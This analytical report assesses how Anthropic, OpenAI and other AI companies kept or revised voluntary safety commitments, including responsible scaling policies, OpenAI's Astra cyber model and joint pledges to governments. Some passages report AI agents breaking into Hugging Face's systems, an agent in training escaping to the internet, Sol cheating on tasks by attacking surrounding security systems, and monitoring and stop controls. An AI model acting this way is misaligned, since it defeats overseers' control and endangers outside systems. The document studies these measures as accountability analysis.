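Anthropic acknowledged these as breaches but judged that they posed minimal risk. Outsiders would probably not have found most of them, so Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing them. But it responded to several of them by easing the rule. Version 2.0, published the same day, extended the testing interval from three months to six and stopped requiring the buffer. Anthropic argued that the old interval had forced its staff to test often instead of thoroughly, and that nobody could yet predict a buffer with confidence. Both arguments are plausible, but they also show that Anthropic had promised more precision than it could deliver.

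In March 2025 Anthropic dropped another commitment, which was to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had developed models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. If it had kept the commitment, the ASL-4 tests would probably have been due around May, when it activated ASL-3.

In May 2025, Anthropic also made the late change to which insiders the ASL-3 security standard covers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a further reason for the change, which is that few employees could steal a model, so they added little to the risk.

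The next threshold was for AI that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company would have had to argue that it had dealt with the risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company liked. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0.

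### Version 2.2 beside version 3.0

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Anthropic does not train or release the model | No such promise |
| Help with known biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better, whatever competitors do |
| Theft of weights by states | Stronger security required at higher thresholds | Stronger security recommended to the whole industry |
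| AI that does AI research | Two thresholds, with a safety case due at the lower one | One threshold, taken from the old higher one |
| Competitors with weaker safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic starts lower, and goes higher if competitors do or if it has a clear lead |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Not covered |

Anthropic weakened its promises for later models but not the safeguards it already had. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set out measures the whole industry should take to keep risks low, but Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

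Anthropic replaced the promise with four things. The first was the safety roadmap, with its non-binding goals. Anthropic also committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. In each report, it must explain why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. If the argument depends heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August divides its argument about the risk from misaligned models into eight claims, some worded as cautiously as "somewhat likely to be mitigated", and includes Claude's review of the argument.

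The third replacement was outside review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see almost everything and publish their findings. But Anthropic only has to commission a review if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and leaves out so much that outsiders could not judge it. Karnofsky accepts that the requirement would ideally start sooner, and says Anthropic is already trying out such reviews voluntarily.

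The last replacement comes closest to the old promise. Anthropic will delay development if it is about to build a model past the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor near the same point has contained the risk of catastrophe and it needs the time to match their safeguards. If only one competitor has a better safeguard that is affordable to copy, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

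Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are each a few months from such a model, and one of the rivals is careless. Neither promise to delay would apply, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are careful. Anthropic gave this same situation as its reason for the rewrite. The new promises bind Anthropic mainly when it would lose little by pausing.

Anthropic made four more revisions between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic may still pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and veto the choice of reviewers.

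Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of biological weapon. Previously, a model reached it if it could significantly help an expert team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new threshold requires more capability, because the model must be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, but less damage, which need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

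Under version 3.4, at least 200 staff see a full Risk Report, where previously everyone with regular clearance did. The version also required Anthropic to disclose each cut in the public version of the report. Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic.

### Testing Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic found its thresholds much blurrier than it had expected. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests in biology, so Anthropic could not argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. This is a good reason to doubt that a threshold can persuade other companies or governments to act. It is a weaker reason to drop a promise about Anthropic's own conduct, because version 2.2 already had a rule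 for doubtful cases, and Anthropic had followed it in May 2025.

Karnofsky adds a better argument about blurred thresholds. If declaring that a model has crossed one would halt the company for years, its staff have a strong incentive to find that it has not, and a lighter penalty makes it easier for them to answer honestly. This is a real problem, especially when the judgement is as subjective as Anthropic described it in February. But any rule with a serious penalty creates the same incentive, and another remedy would be to let someone outside the company decide.

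Anthropic had also hoped that governments would turn such safeguards into law. It complained that federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth instead, although California, New York and the European Union had begun to require safety frameworks. The complaint was fair, but companies help to shape the political climate. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that a company that sees regulation as the only solution should campaign for it harder than Anthropic was. Amodei has since proposed federal legislation in some detail.

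Anthropic's most important reason was that one company alone cannot achieve the safeguards that very capable models need. Its example was SL5, the highest of the think tank RAND's security levels, which is meant to stop the world's best-equipped spies. RAND calls that level "currently not possible". However, the old policy's next standard corresponded to SL4, one level lower, so the example overstates what Anthropic would have had to do first. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic could not have protected itself against even ordinary state-backed attacks within about two years without pausing, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that it amounted to a pause.

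That does not by itself justify dropping the promise, because Anthropic had promised to wait if it could not build the safeguards. Anthropic needed to show that pausing while others continued would do more harm than good. It argued that the least careful developers would then set the pace, and that it would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen".

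The argument depends on two guesses: that Anthropic is a good enough influence for its absence from the frontier to matter, and that a pause would not change what anyone else does. Karnofsky expects that competitors would welcome a pause and politicians would think Anthropic deluded. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted collective action. They think a Risk Report that calls the danger unacceptable but defends the release anyway would draw much less attention. Nobody has tried a long pause, so neither view has been tested.

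### Whether a policy that can change is a commitment

Critics were angrier about what Anthropic had led people to believe. In reply to Karnofsky's post, one wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding and that he should hold them to it. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. A third objection was that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

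Karnofsky conceded that it had been "easy to get the impression" that Anthropic was binding itself to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But he argued that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might set key promises aside if competitors did not make similar ones. He also said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. He had wanted the policy to push companies to work on safeguards, to try out rules that governments might adopt, and to build agreement about the risks, and had never regarded a voluntary pause as a main goal.

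His earlier writing supports him. In his 2024 paper on if-then commitments, he suggested that companies include escape clauses, and he offered wording that would let a company stop complying if a less careful one was close to building more capable models.

Anthropic's own text supports him less well. The first version of its policy made an exception only for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI might help to prevent. In October 2024, a footnote in version 2.0 widened the exception. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, though Anthropic said it would also press the US government to act. Anyone who joined or praised Anthropic before that change therefore had good grounds for thinking that ordinary competition would not release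 it from the promise.

Karnofsky has a personal stake, since he works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, but his account bears on the claim that Anthropic could drop its promise at will. He says he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025 and that it took a year of hard work. That timeline also makes it unlikely that the new version had much to do with the Pentagon's ultimatum, which Hegseth delivered on the day the new version appeared. A rule that takes a year to remove does restrain a company, and this one made Anthropic build the ASL-3 safeguards. But it committed Anthropic only to follow the policy until the policy changed, while many people had thought it was a commitment to pause.

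Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause. As they see it, the company could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last, because a company that relied on the escape clause would have reason to play down how much danger it was adding. They also welcome the coverage of internal models, which no other frontier company explained in such a structured way. They mainly worry that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work, and that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the reports.

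Williams and Freund could also have considered a promise to pause for a limited time. A company that cannot stop for three years may well be able to stop for two months. They do suggest other promises that Anthropic could have made regardless of what its competitors did, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to its safety goals.

### The threshold Anthropic reached in November

Under the definition in force since July, Anthropic reaches the AI research threshold if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research.

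On 5 November 2026, AP (2026) reported an outside group's estimate that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Five days later, Anthropic amended the registration statement for its stock market listing to say that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". It had previously written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the amendment, says with some uncertainty that the model has not crossed the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card describes a single model, while the amendment describes where the company's research is heading.

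Under the current policy, reaching the threshold calls for better security research, complete records of AI development, tests of Claude's alignment and a reviewed Risk Report, but not a pause. Under version 2.2, it might have called for a pause. The higher of that version's research thresholds was a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Karnofsky says people at Anthropic generally took this threshold to require protection against state-backed thieves, which he thought impossible without pausing.

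The old promise might not have stopped Anthropic in November. Its threshold concerned what a model could do, while the November finding rests on a forecast. Anthropic could also have used the escape clause, since its competitors were close behind. But Karnofsky wrote in February that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing such thresholds within two years, so they dropped the promise knowing it might soon bind them. The outcome is "dropped", and the timing makes it look more like a late change than a routine revision.

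The announcement came shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading. On 18 November the Future of Life Institute published a statement condemning the company for racing towards AI that builds itself, according to the Swedish news report *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026). The statement's signatories included a co-founder of xAI and a co-founder of Hugging Face. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that AI self-improvement was its competitive advantage.

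### Slowing down without a promise

By then Amodei had already called for AI companies to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, which made him fear that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two would now be valuable.

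He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like that of employees, that democratic countries coordinate limits on the pace of AI, and that those countries then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators, regardless of what others did. It has kept that promise so far, and Amodei reported in November that the evaluators had started work.

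The other steps depended on other people. Anthropic's October roadmap set a goal of publishing a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's stock market filing that, beyond the evaluators, Anthropic would not slow down on its own. He also thought the filing played down how much the company was willing to give up for safety, and events soon supported him on this point.

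On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve alignment and security, which it had decided were not yet good enough for the next generation of models. Amodei added that no incident had prompted the delay. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that the company will extend the delay if progress by January is not good enough. The company had also put the general release of new frontier models on hold.

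Anthropic held off on training because safeguards were behind, which is close to what the 2023 policy would have required. The difference is that Anthropic chose the standard, has not published it, and will decide alone whether it has met it.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The estimated effect is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic delayed one training run but not its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods and existing models, and use what they learn when they start the postponed run in January. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too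 low, but it would have to be too low by a factor of ten for the effect to approach a month.

Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the delay Anthropic would have needed anyway. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and was about to move on to later stages. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a sham pause. The embedded evaluators are better placed to settle the question, if Anthropic lets them publish the answer.

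As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. This may matter more than the training delay because it recurs with every model and slows the research itself. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of rapid AI progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommends that the law require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as Anthropic's voluntary wait. Lifland thinks this would postpone the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months.

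Lifland would go much further and have companies pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate with China, because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years. Amodei thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and believes careful companies can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and that he has to believe it because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of leading the race in order to improve it.

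Amodei did leave one condition for stopping, writing that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This would have Anthropic stop only if it became convinced that safe AI is impossible, whereas version 2.2 required it to stop unless it could show that a model was safe enough.

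## OpenAI's rules for dangerous models, and the first model to reach the top level

When Anthropic dropped its duty to pause in February 2026, OpenAI still had a similar rule. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must stop developing a model that reaches the top level of danger until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, a model called Astra became the first to reach that level.

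### The rules of December 2023

The first version of OpenAI's rules, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and "model autonomy", which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research without help. OpenAI rated a model low, medium, high or critical in each category.

OpenAI gave each model two ratings per category. It first tested a version without safeguards, adapted to bring out dangerous capabilities, then repeated the tests with safeguards in place. Two red lines depended on the second rating. OpenAI would release a model only if that rating was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if the rating was high or lower.

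OpenAI would rate a new model high if, without safeguards, it could help someone who had taken an introductory biology course make a known biological weapon. OpenAI could keep training the model but could not release it until safeguards had brought the rating down to medium. If the rating without safeguards was critical, OpenAI could only work on making the model safer until safeguards had brought the rating down to high.

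In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz welcomed the document but called it very vague and thought its critical thresholds were too high. He also warned that it would work only if OpenAI followed its spirit and did not game the measurements. OpenAI (2025) repeated both limits in a February 2025 report on its voluntary commitments and replaced them two months later.

### What changed in April 2025

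| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | A rating of medium or lower with safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
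| Condition for further development | A rating of high or lower with safeguards | At Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards, which must then reduce the risk sufficiently |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available |
| Emergency drills | At least once a year | Given lower priority |
| A competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may lower its own, under conditions |

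OpenAI removed persuasion because it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other policies. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information.

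The new condition for release is harder to check from outside. OpenAI used to retest the model with its safeguards in place, but later called that method "flawed". The criticism was reasonable, because a model that refuses test questions gets a low rating even if a determined user could still make it answer. Now OpenAI staff write a report on the safeguards, and an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether they are good enough. A rating that came out too high could embarrass the company, but the word "sufficiently" in the new condition means whatever OpenAI's leaders accept. Those leaders appoint the group's members and are allowed to decide without it.

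OpenAI also lowered the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and raised it for biology. In 2023, a model was Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help, which perhaps no model could ever do. The 2025 version requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems". In biology, OpenAI dropped one of the ways a model could reach Critical, which was by letting anyone make a known weapon.

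The clause about competitors was new. OpenAI may use it only after it has "rigorously" confirmed that another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also share information to show that it is still more protective than that developer. OpenAI would be judging a rival while under commercial pressure, but it must announce any use of the clause, which makes the clause hard to use quietly. OpenAI did not invoke it in its statements about Astra.

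The framework listed safeguards OpenAI might use at the High level but none for Critical. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards for that level. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

### From warning to release in under a month

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of hacking ability, and California later sued over the attack. Astra was not involved. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

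On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. Its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been no higher than High. OpenAI tightened security around Astra, extended monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the stricter requirements.

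OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gave more details. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and feedback, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also said it needed an approach that extended beyond the Preparedness Framework and would revise the framework.

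OpenAI confirmed on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed that summer. Astra again did much better than Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. When experts set it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, it found more flaws and combined them into successful attacks.

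In the same statement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Other filters could still stop the attempts that the models did not refuse. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. That result is encouraging, but OpenAI had modelled the test on the Hugging Face incident, so it is better evidence that Astra will not repeat that failure than that it will avoid others.

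OpenAI released Astra within days. Only a handful of partners at first got its most advanced hacking abilities, according to Fortune (2026).

### Whether the line held

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the April 2025 framework required |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced a possible Critical model and paused the Astra work that fell short of stricter controls | Start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold |
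| 18 August | Reported a two-week training pause, with smaller-scale work continuing | At Critical, halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra | The same |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical level and approved the safeguards | Reduce the risk sufficiently, both in development and before release |

The outcome on release is "kept". OpenAI held Astra back while it strengthened the safeguards, then decided that they met its standard and published some of its evidence. It is less clear whether Astra would have passed the 2023 test, which required a second rating of medium, the level of a model that makes professional hackers more productive at key tasks. OpenAI no longer publishes such ratings, but it could have argued that restricting the most dangerous abilities to trusted partners lowered the risk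 to medium, because the 2023 text accepted restricted access as a safeguard.

It is harder to judge whether OpenAI followed its rule on development. The rule called for a halt, which normally means stopping all work, but OpenAI continued smaller-scale work on Astra. It also restarted its large training run four days before publicly confirming that Astra was Critical.

OpenAI's better defence is that the halt lasts only until it has "specified" Critical safeguards. By 7 August it had drawn up stricter controls, and it stopped the work that did not meet them. OpenAI could also answer that it had not established that Astra had reached the Critical level until 1 September. That defence is weak because Astra's abilities did not change when OpenAI finished assessing them, and the framework also requires extra safeguards for a model that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical.

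Outsiders cannot check whether those controls met a Critical standard, because OpenAI had never published one. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it reached this point, but did not. That expectation was a forecast, so missing it was not a breach, but OpenAI ended up writing the standard while it was already developing the model. If "halt" is read literally, OpenAI breached the rule for a few weeks. "Kept" seems the fairer rating, since the rule exists to prevent work on such a model without adequate protection, and OpenAI paused the work that lacked it.

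The rule also burdened OpenAI, which reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored models used to run. (Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it, since the figure excludes computing that OpenAI does not monitor.) Fortune reported that OpenAI regarded sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so limiting access to Astra's best tools probably reduced its revenue too. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would block some legitimate work by defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). But only 25 days passed between the first warning and OpenAI's judgement that Astra was safe enough to release, so the case does not show what OpenAI would do if the safeguards took a year.

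OpenAI's 2023 framework included a hypothetical case in which staff forecast that a model would become critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI would then stop training the model until safeguards were in place, and an outside audit would confirm the result if qualified auditors were available. But in 2026, tests showed that an existing model had already reached the critical level. Some of the danger was already present by then, because a model can do harm before its release, as the break-in at Hugging Face had shown.

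### The September pause and the withdrawn model

OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. An agent in training had reached the internet through a misconfigured system and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI used the pause to investigate and add two independent barriers.

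The framework required OpenAI only to review its safeguards when it had evidence that they were not working, so the pause went beyond what was required. OpenAI handled the alarm less well. Its monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking it three minutes later, but the agent's work stopped only after two and a half hours. A month earlier, in August, OpenAI had said that when an alert suggested a breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Reaching the internet from a closed environment seems to qualify as such a breach, in which case OpenAI missed its target by about two hours.

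OpenAI also withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, a later version of the model. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* appears to discuss this case, and attributes the halt to safety concerns. The framework required OpenAI to hold the model back if it found that the safeguards did not reduce the risk of severe harm enough. Withdrawing it over a less serious problem would have been voluntary.

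### New rules without a new framework

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, the model runs in isolated environments. Next, OpenAI's staff use it in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. In the last stage, OpenAI offers it to the public. Before each move to the next stage, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review.

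OpenAI accepts that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, and now trains frontier models without an internet connection. It has its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environments, so that it can find weaknesses before a model in training does. A central "Control Room" can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and the output also stops if the Control Room fails. The system would shorten a delay like September's only if the delay came from carrying out the decision to stop rather than from making it.

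These controls address the danger a model can pose while its developer is still training and testing it, which the Preparedness Framework largely neglected. But the document is organised by how OpenAI uses a model, not by how dangerous the model is, so it does not replace the High and Critical levels. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, much of the document describes what OpenAI does now. OpenAI could change most of these practices without breaking a promise, although the required reviews come closer to a red line.

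OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor to the framework by early December 2026, more than three months after it announced the rewrite.

In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star", and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. The April 2025 text therefore remains the latest version. It still contains no Critical standard, although OpenAI has had a Critical model on the market since September.

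The gap could soon matter in another category, AI self-improvement. A model is Critical there if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it speeds up AI progress to five times the 2024 rate for several months. OpenAI would again have to halt development until it had specified safeguards. Anthropic said in November that it had met its own threshold, which requires only a doubling of the normal rate, though the two companies measure from different baselines.

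OpenAI would prefer rules that also bind its competitors. Around the start of December, it proposed that developers agree on a series of capability limits and show that their safeguards work before exceeding each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not define the first limit or how a company would pass the check, so it does not yet commit OpenAI to anything.

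### The dispute over the preparedness team

A framework also depends on the people who apply it. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

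Neither side disputes that senior staff within existing teams took over responsibility for particular risks. They disagree about whether a group arranged that way is still a team. Constantin's original article objected that no single team now had the whole picture. According to OpenAI, Jain does, and the Safety Advisory Group still reviews all the categories together.

Even if the Financial Times was right, OpenAI did not breach the framework in force at the time. In the 2023 version, OpenAI promised a dedicated preparedness team that would keep the risk ratings up to date and report monthly to the company's leaders and board. The 2025 version, which replaced it more than a year before the reorganisation, gives no role to such a team.

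By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. The pauses in August and September support the second claim, but they don't show whether the culture was broken, which Robinson was better placed to judge than outsiders are.

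### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI had made a simpler promise about safety work earlier, in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over four years.

The words "to date" limited the promise to a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing capacity. If capacity tripled in the following year, that amount would be less than 7 per cent of the new total. OpenAI also gave no schedule, so it could have supplied an equal share each year or left most of it until the end.

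The team reportedly never got close to 20 per cent. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Leike, who resigned that month, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever left the same week as Leike, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year into the four-year period, moving its remaining members to other research groups.

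OpenAI promised the computing power to an effort, not a particular team, and set no yearly amounts, so it could argue that work by other teams counts and that it has until July 2027. It may already have supplied the promised amount, since a fifth of the computing power it had in 2023 is probably small by its current standards. But OpenAI announced the team and the computing power together, and it closed the team after reportedly refusing it much of what it asked for. The promise is best described as "apparently breached", though the evidence comes mostly from anonymous sources. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how much computing power the team received.

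## Joint promises to governments, and how far they were met

Most promises in the earlier cases came from single companies that chose their own words. In July 2023 and again in May 2024, groups of companies made identical promises to governments, so outsiders could score the companies against the same text.

### Eight promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. On the White House list, the companies commit to:

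1. test models for dangerous abilities and other risks, using both staff and outsiders;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. invest in protecting unreleased model weights from outsiders and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop ways to show that audio or images came from an AI;
6. publish a report on every significant new model, covering its abilities, limits and safety tests;
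7. prioritise research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Few of these promises are red lines. A company can "work toward" sharing information for years without sharing any, and there is no agreed amount of research that makes a subject a priority. The sixth promise is the easiest to check, because it applies when a company releases a model and the report either exists or doesn't. But it sets no deadline for the report, which later mattered in a dispute over Google.

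### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight promises into 30 indicators, each worth one point or nothing, and looked for evidence in what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately made all 480 scoring decisions and agreed on 76 per cent of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

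One indicator comes from the seventh promise, in which companies commit to "empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a product. To earn the point, a company had to publicly identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or real authority. Google passed because it had made trust and safety assessments part of its pre-launch process. Inflection passed because its team could use a full range of tools to block malicious users. The other 14 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate document, so the company might have had a strong team that it never described, a weak one, or none.

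The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple scored lowest, with 13. The companies did worst on the promise to secure model weights, averaging 17 per cent, or 8 of 48 possible points across three indicators. Eleven companies earned no points on this promise, and only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats.

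These scores can understate how well companies kept their promises. Only the sixth promise requires a company to publish anything, and details of how a company guards its weights could help a thief. The 17 per cent is therefore weak evidence that companies guarded their weights badly. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company passed each of the three indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed something safely. Some companies also lost points through carelessness. Salesforce cited its rewards for finding software flaws but did not say that they covered its AI systems.

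The scores can also overstate compliance. The promise on marking AI-made audio and images had the highest average, 92 per cent, but half of the companies made no such models and so passed most of its indicators automatically. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. Wang and colleagues also excluded press reports and leaks, which was fair to the companies but left their own accounts unchallenged. OpenAI earned the point for advancing safety research in 2024, although it dissolved its Superalignment team that year.

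Even an accurate score would not show that the promises changed what the companies did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but any company does that when it wants to sell a product. The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the promises fitted the first group's existing practices better.

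### The election accord

In February 2024, 27 AI and social media companies signed an accord in Munich on deceptive AI content in elections. A year later, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), by the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, compared what the companies had reported with the accord's eight commitments.

The companies had three chances to report. Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024, and 85 per cent sent him some information. Fewer than half supplied an update for the accord's website, and 12 of the 27 answered a request from the Brennan Center in December. On average, the reports addressed about two thirds of the commitments. One commitment was to be more transparent with the public, so a company that stayed silent arguably fell short of it.

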